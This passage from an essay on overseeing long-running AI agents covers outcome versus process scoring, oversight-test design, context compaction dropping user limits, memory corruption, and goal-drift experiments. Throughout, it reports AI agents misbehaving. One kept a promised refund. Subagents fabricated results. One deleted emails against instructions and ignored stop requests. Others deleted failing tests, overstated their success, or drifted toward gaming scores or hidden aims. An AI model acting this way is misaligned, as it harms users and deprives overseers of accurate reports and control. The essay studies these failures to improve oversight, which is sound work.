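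A smaller exercise at Epoch AI, a research organisation, had a similar result. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether they could automate its jobs. It concluded that they could not yet do so (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### What a final score hides

All these evaluations rely mainly on outcome scoring, which judges the finished product. Process scoring judges how the agent produced it. The agent that measured a single fly and passed would do well on outcome scoring and badly on process scoring.

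Business simulations make the difference especially clear because money is a simple measure of the outcome. In Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in early 2026. During that run, it promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money, which slightly raised its score.

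A poor outcome can be just as uninformative. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a real shop in its San Francisco office, and the shop lost money at first. The balance showed the loss, but only the records showed that staff had talked the agent into giving discounts and that it had sold some goods for less than it paid.

The logs of the shadow evaluations also recorded problems that readers of the papers could not have known about. In one run, the agent left an access token, which works like a password, among the project's files. On five occasions, agents working under the main agent invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught this each time and none of those results reached the final papers. An overseer would still want to know about the false reports, as well as the token.

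Process scoring has drawbacks too. It takes much longer, and a grader may mark down a sound method because it is unfamiliar. People can also read the same log and disagree about what went wrong. Some of the shadow evaluation's collaborators thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought the agents had become locked into an early belief. An overseer could suggest new ideas to an uncreative agent, but if the agent is locked into a belief, it may be better to start a new agent that has not seen the failed attempts.

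### Few runs, high costs and graders who disagree

An overseer will find it difficult to predict from these results how her own run will go. The shadow evaluations consisted of five runs on two questions, including two early trials that the original authors did not grade. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail two attempts in a row 25% of the time, and one that succeeded three-quarters of the time would do so about 6% of the time. The logs are better evidence than the count of failures because they show similar mistakes in every run.

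More runs would help, but they are expensive, mostly because of the human time they take. GPT-5.5 went through all 196 stages of SlopCodeBench for about $296, with programs doing the marking. But the team spent over a hundred hours analysing logs for the shadow evaluations, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Even checkable tasks become expensive once they are long enough. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

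Human graders often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are consistent because if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers, and only 12 or 13 of those are the same, they disagree on about 25 papers.

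Careful design can reduce the disagreement but not remove it. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their differences and revise their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident in their comparison. Even then, the team estimates that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model that scored 77% on this test would do about as well as a human researcher, despite missing nearly a quarter of the questions.

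Similarly, if two hydrologists at the flood agency would disagree about whether to replace part of the model, one hydrologist's verdict on the agent's choice is only weak evidence about whether it was right.

### Testing the oversight instead of the agent

Even with better scores of this kind, the hydrologist would not know whether her daily half-hour does any good. The personas agent narrowed its search at about hour five. An overseer on a daily schedule would have checked about nineteen hours later, and we can't tell from the study whether she would have noticed the problem or whether pointing it out would have helped. The team did intervene in the runs by repairing a fault in the harness, giving each agent an extra day and asking for more readable drafts. The extra day didn't save either paper, but nobody tried sending an agent back to an idea it had abandoned too soon.

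To test oversight, evaluators would have to keep the agent's work the same and vary the supervision. METR's recent pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), has part of this design. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of their own active time to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot measured what a person and a model produced together, so it doesn't show how many of the model's mistakes the person caught. An oversight test could also assign people at random, but to different supervision timetables instead of different models.

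For example, evaluators could record an AI agent's ten-day run on a flood task and show it to many hydrologists. Half of them would review each day's work for 30 minutes. The others would review the work in two sittings of two and a half hours each, one at the midpoint and one at the end. Each hydrologist would spend five hours in total.

The evaluators would need to know exactly what went wrong in the run and when. They could plant the faults or copy them from real incidents. For example, the rainfall data might shift by an hour on the afternoon of day three, and the agent might open the reserved years on day five. Some runs should contain no serious fault, because otherwise an overseer who raised the alarm every time would get a perfect score.

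Besides the share of faults that people found, evaluators would need to measure how long each fault went unnoticed. If a hydrologist spotted the rainfall error on the morning of day six, the agent would already have built more than two days of work on it. Evaluators would also have to count false alarms, which can waste days of a run, and record the human time that each discovery took. They would need to weight faults by seriousness, since using the reserved data could ruin the final test, while a badly labelled graph might waste five minutes.

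Evaluators can use a recording of an agent's work to test only whether people notice faults, because the recorded agent can't respond to corrections. To find out whether the corrections work, evaluators would have to restart the agent from a saved copy of its state, with and without the correction. They would need to do this several times, because the same agent can act differently from the same starting point.

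The final quality of the work is a poor measure of oversight. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 5% of runs, about 95 runs out of 100 will have no serious mistake even if nobody checks them. Evaluators can learn whether an overseer helps only from the other five, which is another reason to plant faults.

Such a test would also have to be fairly large. Suppose people find a particular fault 60% of the time under one timetable and 80% under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators would need about 82 people in each group. At five hours each, comparing two timetables on one fault would take 820 hours of expert time.

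## What an agent carries from one session to the next

By day six, the flood agent has produced far more text than its model can process at once, so it writes that morning's progress note from whatever it and the harness kept from the first five days. If they kept the wrong things, the agent may continue to work competently, but on a slightly different job from the one the hydrologist gave it.

During a run, information can be stored in five places. The model's weights are the numbers training produced. They contain general knowledge, such as how rivers respond to rain, and normally stay fixed during a run, so nothing the agent learns about this river goes into them. The context is the text the model receives for its next step. Notes are text the agent writes for later use, such as a plan or a progress file. Work products are the code, cleaned data, plots and forecasts the job produces. The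 event log is the harness's record of each action and its result.

| Place | Example from the flood run | Who writes it | What the hydrologist can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | General knowledge of hydrology | The company that trained the model | Nothing useful, only billions of numbers |
| Context | The last few hours of commands and results | The harness assembles it | All of it, if the harness saves a copy |
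| Notes | "Gauge 14 moved in 2019" | The agent | All of it |
| Work products | The new forecasting code | The agent | All of it, though checking code takes time |
| Event log | Every command, with its time and output | The harness | All of it in principle, but there is far too much |

### From a full context window to a new session

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Several leading models of 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. When the flood agent runs a command, both the command and its output go into the context, so a few long error reports can take up as much room as a novel.

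Models become less accurate well before their context window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85% as the context grows, even when it still contains all the information the model needs. The range is wide because the drop depends heavily on the model and the task. Some harnesses therefore shorten the context early, while others wait until it is 90% or 95% full.

Shortening usually means compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier text so that work can continue. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a typical version. When the remaining space falls below a threshold, the model writes a summary of the work so far. The harness then builds a new context from that summary and the most recent exchanges, kept word for word. At the next compaction, as *RECAP* (2026) sets out, the agent summarises its current context, including the previous summary. After five compactions,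 whatever remains in the context from the first hours of work has been summarised five times.

A session may end because of a crash or a time limit, or because the harness ends it on purpose. The new session starts with its standing instructions and whatever notes or summary the harness supplies. The agent then typically reads the plan, checks recent file changes and runs some tests to see what works. In a deliberate restart, which Anthropic calls a context reset, the harness clears the context completely and starts a fresh agent with a structured handoff document. A reset removes the clutter that compaction can leave behind, but the new agent depends on the handoff for anything it can't find in the files.

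### Resuming after a crash

Software engineers use a method called durable execution to let long jobs resume after a crash. As *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains, the system records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again, skips the steps it has already completed, and rebuilds its state from the recorded results.

Suppose the flood agent downloads rainfall data, cleans it and starts a nine-hour training job, and the harness crashes six hours into the job. A durable record of these steps lets the restarted harness reuse the downloaded and cleaned data, detect that the training job is already running and wait for it. Otherwise, the agent might download everything again and start a second job alongside the first.

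A crash can also happen after an action but before it is recorded. If a stock-ordering agent places an order and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, the record shows no completed order, so the harness tries again and the factory may receive two deliveries. The usual remedy is to give each order a unique number so the supplier's system can recognise and ignore a repeat. If the supplier has no such system, the agent should check whether the first order exists before sending another.

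Even a perfectly restored run can be wrong, because the world may have changed while it was paused. A supplier may raise a price the day after a manager approves it. In the flood run, the agent might pause on Friday to ask about a faulty gauge, and a technician might repair the gauge over the weekend. On Monday the harness would restore the agent's state exactly, including a correction that the gauge no longer needs. Durable execution can't prevent this, so before acting, the agent has to recheck anything that could have changed.

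### How Anthropic and Cursor pass work on

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, draws on how human engineers work. As Osmani describes it, an initialiser agent runs once, turns the request into a structured list of features and writes a script that prepares the workspace for later sessions. In each of these, a coding agent works on one feature, runs the tests, writes a progress note and saves its changes. The feature list matters for oversight because it fixes what "finished" means in a file outside the agent's context. The instructions also forbid the agent to remove or edit tests, since agents often "fixed" a failing test by deleting it.

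Anthropic later dropped parts of this design. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. Compaction didn't fix this, so the harness used context resets. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early, and Anthropic called the resets "dead weight". A harness from March 2026 ran as one continuous session with automatic compaction. It had a planner that wrote the specification, a generator that built the software and an evaluator that tested it, and they communicated through files. At first the generator and evaluator agreed on detailed criteria before each stage, including 27 for one level editor. When Opus 4.6 arrived, Anthropic removed the stages and had the evaluator check the work once at the end.

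These changes made sense for building software, but they also removed points where a person would naturally check the work. An overseer can read the list of criteria for a stage in five minutes. One continuous session with a single check at the end produces fewer such documents, even if the software is just as good.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a system of agents work on a web browser for a week without human intervention. The system made about ten million tool calls and, at its peak, saved around 1,000 changes to the code per hour.

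In the first multi-agent version, agents with equal roles coordinated through a shared file that only one could edit at a time. Twenty agents did the work of one to three because most were waiting for the file. In the final version, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and does no coding. It can hand parts of the request to subplanners, and workers carry out single tasks on their own copies of the code. A worker has no information about the wider project. When it finishes, it writes one handoff covering what it did and any concerns, findings or departures from the task, which the system sends to the planner that assigned the task.

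With this arrangement, no single agent has to hold the whole project in its context. But a planner learns what happened mainly through handoffs, much as the hydrologist does through progress notes. Cursor also tried to keep long-lived agents on course by having them summarise their context automatically near its limit, regularly reminding them of their aims, and having them frequently rewrite their scratchpad, a file of working notes, instead of adding to the end of it.

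### How a limit disappears

In any harness, stored information can fail in three ways. Loss means something the agent still needs is missing, as when a summary leaves out the rule about the two reserved years. Corruption means the stored version is wrong, as when "gauge 14 may have moved" becomes "gauge 14 moved". Staleness means a note was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is, as when "gauge 14 is offline" stays in the file after the gauge is repaired.

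In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that the agent then "lost my original instruction". It began deleting emails and continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

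In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary dropped the limit in 75 sessions, and the agent broke it in 28 of those (about 37%). In the 25 sessions where the summary kept the limit, the agent broke it in 2 (8%). In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found a similar pattern across several models. In 81 compacted episodes, agents broke the rule 40% of the time when it was missing from the summary and never when it was present.

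Summaries vary widely in how often they drop limits. In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, compaction kept 17% of limits on average, though that average includes several small models and two crude methods that kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting.

The most relevant evidence for long runs comes from Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They gave stronger models long jobs, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent could run but not inspect. The instructions for that job contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the summary lacked about one rule after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the harness's prompt included an explicit request for constraints.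 The average number of missing rules varied widely by model, from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Frequent compaction did not measurably change the quality of work by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller context window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one benchmark. Salle and colleagues explain the general pattern by noting that the agent can recover its progress from its own files, while a rule that appeared only in the original message exists nowhere else. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the work, which doesn't include the rules.

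The same bias appeared in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. Summaries kept 81% of users' requirements overall. They lost only 6.2% of requests for features, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Both of the hydrologist's limits are instructions about what to leave alone. An agent that had lost them could still show her a steadily improving model every morning.

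If an agent breaks a rule that is missing from its summary, the omission didn't necessarily cause the violation. Some agents in the program-rebuilding test broke the rules, but they started before the first compaction, so forgetting can't have been the original cause. An agent already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in its summary.

Chen's results suggest that limits specific to an organisation, such as a spending cap, most need protection. Compaction raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, which models tend to follow anyway, by only 6 points. An agent that loses the instruction "Do not touch the live warning system" may still follow it out of ordinary caution. It is less likely to follow "Leave the last two years unused" without being told, because recent data are usually the most useful for forecasting.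 The model that writes the summary also matters. In Chen's test, GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

### Twenty compactions

Even a small risk at each compaction becomes serious over a long run. If a limit has a 98% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving *n* of them is:

chance of survival = 0.98^*n*

That is about 82% for ten compactions and 67% for twenty. Twenty is not extreme, since the GPT models in Salle and colleagues' experiments averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, even though runs lasted ten hours at most.

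The assumed 98% is also generous. In the program-rebuilding test, about 36% of the rules were still in the summary after the tenth compaction, or about 90% survival per compaction. At that rate, only 13% would survive twenty compactions. The risk isn't constant, though, and nearly a third of the rules disappeared at the first compaction.

The harness can counter this by reinserting the brief, word for word, at the start of every session. Suppose the flood run has ten sessions with two evenly spaced compactions in each, and each compaction still has a 98% chance of keeping a given limit. Reinserting the brief raises the chance that the limit is in the context when the run ends from 67% to 96%, because only the last two compactions could have removed it. On average, the agent works without the limit for about 2% of the run instead of 18%.

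However, the chance that the limit is lost at some point is still 33%, because the number of compactions is still twenty. If the agent uses the reserved data during the few hours without the limit, the final test is still spoiled. The harness therefore has to restore the brief after every compaction as well as at the start of each session.

Chen tested this with seven models, and none broke the rule while it was in full view. After one compaction they broke it 30% of the time on average, and in a separate test with four rounds of compaction, 78% of the time. When the harness restored the rule word for word after each compaction, violations returned to zero. The rule took up about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of the actions it allowed. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which makes losing the rule more likely, but this doesn't weaken the case for a remedy that uses so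 few tokens.

Restoring a rule does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the limit to their email agent straight after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. Their agent used an older model, and in at least one session the summary had also changed the job to deleting promotional emails and spam, so the agent received the reminder alongside a wrong description of its task. This is another reason to keep the reserved river data on a separate machine.

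The harness also has to insert the current version of the brief. If the hydrologist adds a limit on day four and the harness keeps inserting the text from day one, the new limit may be lost like any other message. She could keep the brief in a file that she updates and the agent can only read. Wang and colleagues automated part of this with a small model that reads each user message and copies any limits into a separate list. The list kept over 90% of the limits. In a test with two possible answers, adding the list to the summary raised compliance from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%.

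### How a guess becomes a fact

Corruption is harder to spot than loss because the notes still mention the topic. Suppose the hydrologist says on day two that gauge 14 might be unreliable, and the agent writes down "gauge 14 is unreliable". On day five, in a new session, the agent discards ten years of the gauge's readings because nothing in the note shows that the hydrologist was unsure.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of change with 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated something directly. In the other, the same claim came from a source the user had not endorsed, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models then wrote memories using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from existing memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, the model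 stored some unconfirmed claims as established facts or standing rules. In the remaining combination, it stored none of the unconfirmed claims at all.

Across all combinations, the models kept an unconfirmed claim and gave it too much authority in 17.8% of cases. The rate was this low because they left out most unconfirmed claims. When they kept one, they gave it too much authority about two-thirds of the time. Agents that received such a memory took an action the user had not authorised in about half of the tests.

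Recording a claim's source helps keep models from overstating its authority. Models told to keep the claim overstated its authority in 55.8% of cases. That fell to 9.9% when the instructions also asked for the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed. In a test of a complete system, automatic source labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero and barely changed success on legitimate tasks. The conversations were about airlines, shops and telecoms, so the rates may differ in research. Even so, the hydrologist can easily ask for a source and a level of confidence beside each finding.

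Repeated rewriting can also damage notes that started out correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without notes. The researchers gave the model the correct solutions and had it update a file of lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles when using the file. When it instead wrote the lessons in one pass from the same solutions, it still solved every puzzle, so the damage came from the rewriting.

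Zhang and colleagues found that models merged cases that had little in common and dropped the conditions a lesson depended on. The flood agent might correctly note that smoothing the rainfall data helps on slow lowland rivers, then shorten this to "smoothing helps" and apply it to a mountain stream. Stronger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. When GPT-5.5 had full control over its own notes, its score on another set of puzzles rose from 78% to 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps.

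This seems to conflict with Cursor's practice of rewriting the scratchpad often, but both can be right. A scratchpad that is never rewritten grows until old plans fill the context. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, though, agents that could keep raw records of past problems did much better than agents that had to turn everything into lessons. A sensible compromise is to keep the original records unchanged and let the agent rewrite only a short working note.

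### How a true note becomes false

Notes also go out of date, often without anything openly contradicting them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. A good assistant would stop recommending bike routes, even though the user never mentioned giving up cycling. Across 400 scenarios of this kind, the best model tested answered 55.2% of questions correctly. The test covered whether a model recognised that the old fact no longer held, rejected questions that assumed it did, and acted on the new situation without a prompt. Models often failed to use newer information that was available to them.

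In the flood run, a note that the agency measures river levels hourly would become false if a technician switched the gauges to fifteen-minute readings. If the agent sees only the new data files, it has to infer that its timing assumptions no longer apply.

Dates on an agent's notes help only if they show when the information was observed. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave small models an outdated note about a meeting room along with the correct room from a calendar. The largest model, with eight billion parameters, never followed the note when it was plainly old. When the note appeared to be newer than the calendar entry, the model followed it at least 94% of the time, and a one-day difference was enough to cause a sharp jump. These models are tiny compared with those that do days of research, so the percentages don't carry over. But a scratchpad that the agent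 rewrites every day could mislead it in the same way, because an observation from day one would sit in a file dated day six. Each note should therefore carry the date of the observation as well as the date of the edit.

### Whether the notes are a faithful record

An agent's progress file can look like a scientist's lab notebook, and it is often the only thing the overseer has time to read. Cursor's handoffs cover concerns and departures from the task, which the finished code might not reveal. A note about an abandoned idea can keep the hydrologist from suggesting it again.

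But the agent writes these notes about its own work, mainly so that it can continue that work. Anthropic found that agents asked to assess their own output tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. In early runs, even the separate evaluator identified real problems, then persuaded itself that they were minor and approved the work. Lin reports that in an early single-agent version of the browser project, the agent often stopped to announce success when the project was far from finished. The false reports by subordinate agents in the shadow evaluations are another reason not to take notes at face value.

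None of this evidence gives an error rate for progress notes. To measure one, researchers would have to check each statement in the notes from many long runs against the event log. The compaction experiments come closest, and they show that summaries are least reliable about what the agent must not do, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

The event log is better evidence because the harness writes it as things happen. In Anthropic's hosted system, the log stays complete after compaction, and the agent can reread the events before a particular action. But the agent will only look if it realises that something is missing. Salle and colleagues saved the full earlier context in a file and told the agent where it was, but the quality of the work did not improve.

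Nobody can read a log of ten million tool calls, so Lin's team used an AI system to search theirs for patterns. A log can also be incomplete. If the flood agent runs a program that opens a data file, the harness may record the command but not the file, so the separate access logs are still needed.

The hydrologist can use the agent's notes as a guide to the log. If the notes say that it tested the new model on twelve rivers, she can find the command and count the rivers in the output. To look for omissions, she has to start from her own brief instead of the notes. She can search the log for the name of the reserved dataset and check that both limits are still in the latest compaction summary. If one is missing, the earlier summaries will show when it was dropped, and she can start by reviewing the work done since then.

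## When a change of course is drift

Few ten-day runs end with the plan they started with. By the sixth morning, the flood agent may have changed its method twice, and the hydrologist has to decide whether either change is a problem. A change of method that still serves the brief is a plan revision, which is part of the work she delegated. Goal drift is a move away from the brief's aim or limits without the overseer's approval.

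A change of course is drift only if the run first followed the brief. An agent that opens the reserved data in its first hour has broken a limit, but it has not drifted. A careful check on the first day can catch an agent that disobeys from the start, but not drift, which appears only later.

The definition covers both the aim and the limits because an agent can follow one without the other. The flood agent could work only on reducing error and still break both limits. A combined score can't show whether an agent lost its aim or broke its limits, but *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that earlier studies usually tested the two together.

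The overseer can also change the brief. If the hydrologist decides on day four that earlier warnings matter more than smaller errors, the agent should change course. Agents have difficulty with this. In one test from *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), they scored 0.73 out of 1 when the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed it, but 0.47 when the user reached that request through changes made over the same number of turns.

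Silence is harder to interpret, because the hydrologist approves a change only if she understands what is changing. Suppose the agent writes in its day-three note that it will "concentrate on typical conditions", and she reads past the phrase without objecting. If her silence counted as approval, an agent could make any change legitimate by mentioning it somewhere in a long note.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

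Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time, and make no claim about the agent's internal state. This definition suits an overseer, who can observe actions but not motives. But the same actions can have several explanations, and the right remedy depends on which one is correct.

An agent may drift because it has forgotten an instruction, for example after compaction, and restoring the text will probably stop that drift. But an agent can also forget an instruction without ever breaking it, or drift with the whole brief still in its context.

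Gaming the measure, which researchers call reward hacking, means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to reflect. An agent that does this from the start hasn't drifted, but one that tries honestly for three days, gets stuck and then exploits a flaw in the scoring script has. The overseer then has to correct the agent and fix the script.

An agent with a hidden aim never adopted the goal in its brief, and cooperated only until it had a chance to do something else. Reminding it of the brief would be pointless, because it already knows what the overseer wants. But when it acts, it looks just like an agent that has drifted. To tell the two apart, a reviewer would need evidence from before the change, such as early preparations, and might find none.

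Drift can be hard to see in any single action. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as emerging gradually from individually plausible actions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives the example of a Claude agent assigned to make a profit from an office vending business. Over three weeks, customers talked it into giving away so much that the business went broke. A reviewer who looked at only one discount might have found nothing wrong.

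### Four changes of course on the flood model

Suppose the agent discovers on day two that gauge 14 has read 30 cm too high since a flood shifted it, and spends a day correcting the record. The brief doesn't mention gauge records, but better data should produce better forecasts, so this is plan revision. If the agent also wrote its corrections into the database that the live warning system uses, that would be drift. "Correcting" readings mainly where the model had forecast them badly would be gaming the measure.

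People could reasonably disagree about an agent that reduces average error while its flood forecasts get worse. If the hydrologist asked only for lower error, the agent did what she asked, and she should have written a better brief. But a flood agency's forecasts have an obvious purpose, and a human modeller who made the same choice would get little sympathy. The history of the run helps to settle whether the agent drifted. It did if it spent four days on flood peaks, found them difficult and switched to the average because that number fell faster. If it worked on the average from day one, it didn't drift, and either it misunderstood the aim or the brief misstated it.

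Using the reserved data is the clearest case of drift, provided the agent had left them alone until then. The agent is still trying to reduce error, so its aim hasn't changed, but it has crossed an explicit limit. Better forecasts can't make up for a spoiled final test. Only minor contact, such as opening the file to check its date range, is debatable. That probably does no damage, but the agent should have asked first, and the hydrologist can't easily confirm that it looked at nothing else.

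The most disputed case is an agent that spends four days on a tool it needed for an hour. It might build a viewer for comparing rainfall with river levels, which is a sensible way to find timing errors. Neither limit is at risk, and the agent can plausibly say that every feature helps the forecasts. The agent may be bad at managing time, or the viewer may have replaced the forecasts as its goal. Arike and colleagues call it intrinsification when an agent adopts a means as a permanent objective.

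The hydrologist could check what the agent did once the viewer was good enough for its hour's work. If the agent spent four days fixing faults that stopped the viewer from working at all, it was inefficient. If the viewer worked by lunchtime on the first day and the agent kept adding features, it drifted from then on, using up nearly 40% of the run.

Real agents have done much the same. AI Village is a project that gives models from several companies their own computers and a shared chat, and assigns them open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 neglected their assigned goals and worked on spreadsheets for weeks.

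### Competing goals in a trading simulation

Arike and colleagues' experiment from May 2025 is an early attempt to measure goal drift. They gave an agent the role of portfolio manager at an invented firm. Its instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while events in the simulation favoured another, such as maximising profit. Each stock suited one goal or the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing. Each step was one quarter, in which the agent received new information and could buy and sell stocks.

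The researchers tried to get the agent to abandon its assigned goal in two ways. In the first, they pressured it with emails from dissatisfied stakeholders and news of more successful rivals, but never directly ordered it to change its goal. Once it gave in, they sent it favourable news about its new strategy. In the second, called goal switching, they instructed the agent to pursue profit temporarily as a means to lower emissions, then return to the emissions goal when the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to notice for itself when the fund reached that size. By then, more than 95% of its portfolio was in stocks that suited the profit goal.

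Drift through action measures how the agent spends its money:

drift through action = *a*(baseline) − *a*(test)

Here *a* is the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its assigned goal. If it invests 80% in such stocks when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction measures what the agent fails to sell after goal switching:

drift through inaction = *h*(test) − *h*(baseline)

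Here *h* is the share of the final portfolio in stocks that suit the temporary goal. If an undisturbed agent ends with 5% in high-emission stocks and an agent returning from the profit phase still holds 40%, the score is 0.35. Negative results count as zero, so both scores run from 0 to 1.

The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, repeating each test with 20 random settings. When the agents were under pressure and their instructions only stated the goal, drift through action was between 0.25 and 0.37 for the low-emissions goal and between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal. Stronger instructions, which told the agent to pursue its one goal and ignore the other, nearly eliminated this drift.

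The high scores under the simpler instructions may therefore partly reflect a reasonable interpretation of those instructions. A fund manager whose stakeholders complain about pollution might think the stakeholders are entitled to influence the strategy. Whether changing the strategy in response is drift depends on whose approval counts, which the simpler instructions did not specify.

Goal switching was harder, even with the stronger instructions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, and only slight drift through inaction after a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens.

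Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks after the switch, but the longer the profit phase had been, the more it failed to sell the old ones. In the flood run, the agent might add a temporary rainfall correction while a gauge is broken and leave it in place after the repair. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's new actions that day would miss the problem, because all of them could be correct.

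The researchers tested three explanations for drift after goal switching:

| Possible cause | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions are too far back in the text | They replaced the profit phase with one token, repeated to the same length | Much less drift in nearly every case |
| The agent continues the pattern of its earlier actions | They replaced the agent's messages in the profit phase with random strings | More drift as the number of such messages grew |
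| The agent reasons too little about its main goal | They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continue each other's profit phases | GPT-4o mini drifted less and Sonnet drifted more, but most differences could be chance |

The results fit pattern-matching best. After 32 quarters of buying profitable stocks, the context contains 32 examples of doing so, and the model tends to produce another. But Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. The test with random strings also has a weakness, because an agent that copies random strings can't use its trading tools and so gets the maximum drift score without pursuing profit.

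All four models are now old. The team advised against using the simulation to compare later models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already showed almost no drift.

### How newer models inherit drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models and still more explicit instructions. It scored drift at each step instead of adding it up, so an agent's score could recover. When all the money is invested, the score is the share of it in the wrong stocks.

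When the assigned goal was profit, every newer model's drift stayed at or very close to zero through 30 quarters of pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

The team then took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters and had each newer model continue it for ten more. The assigned goal was still in the instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued GPT-4o mini's drift and generally increased it. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

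When the inherited history included a 32-quarter goal-switching phase, GPT-5.1 was the only model that reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters. The others mostly put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones, so drift through inaction persisted in newer models.

Strictly speaking, these newer models didn't drift, because they had never followed the goal in that run. An earlier model drifted, and the newer ones failed to return the run to its goal. The distinction would matter little to a hydrologist who switched to a stronger model on day six, hoping for a fresh judgement, if that model continued the old mistake more skilfully.

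An agent's history can also outweigh a change in the brief. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then, without announcing the change, edited the original instructions to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT and Gemini models did. Some models may not have noticed the edit, so an overseer who changes a brief should also tell the agent in a new message.

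The inheritance effect depends heavily on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but was under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models that took over GPT-4o mini's drifted queue recovered. Sorting a queue is simpler than rebalancing a portfolio, which may explain the difference. Unclear instructions also caused some of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably in the trading task only when it was told to use its whole budget, including money in existing holdings. The main result comes from one inherited history and ten runs per model, so another history might have produced a different ranking.

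### Instructions that lose their hold

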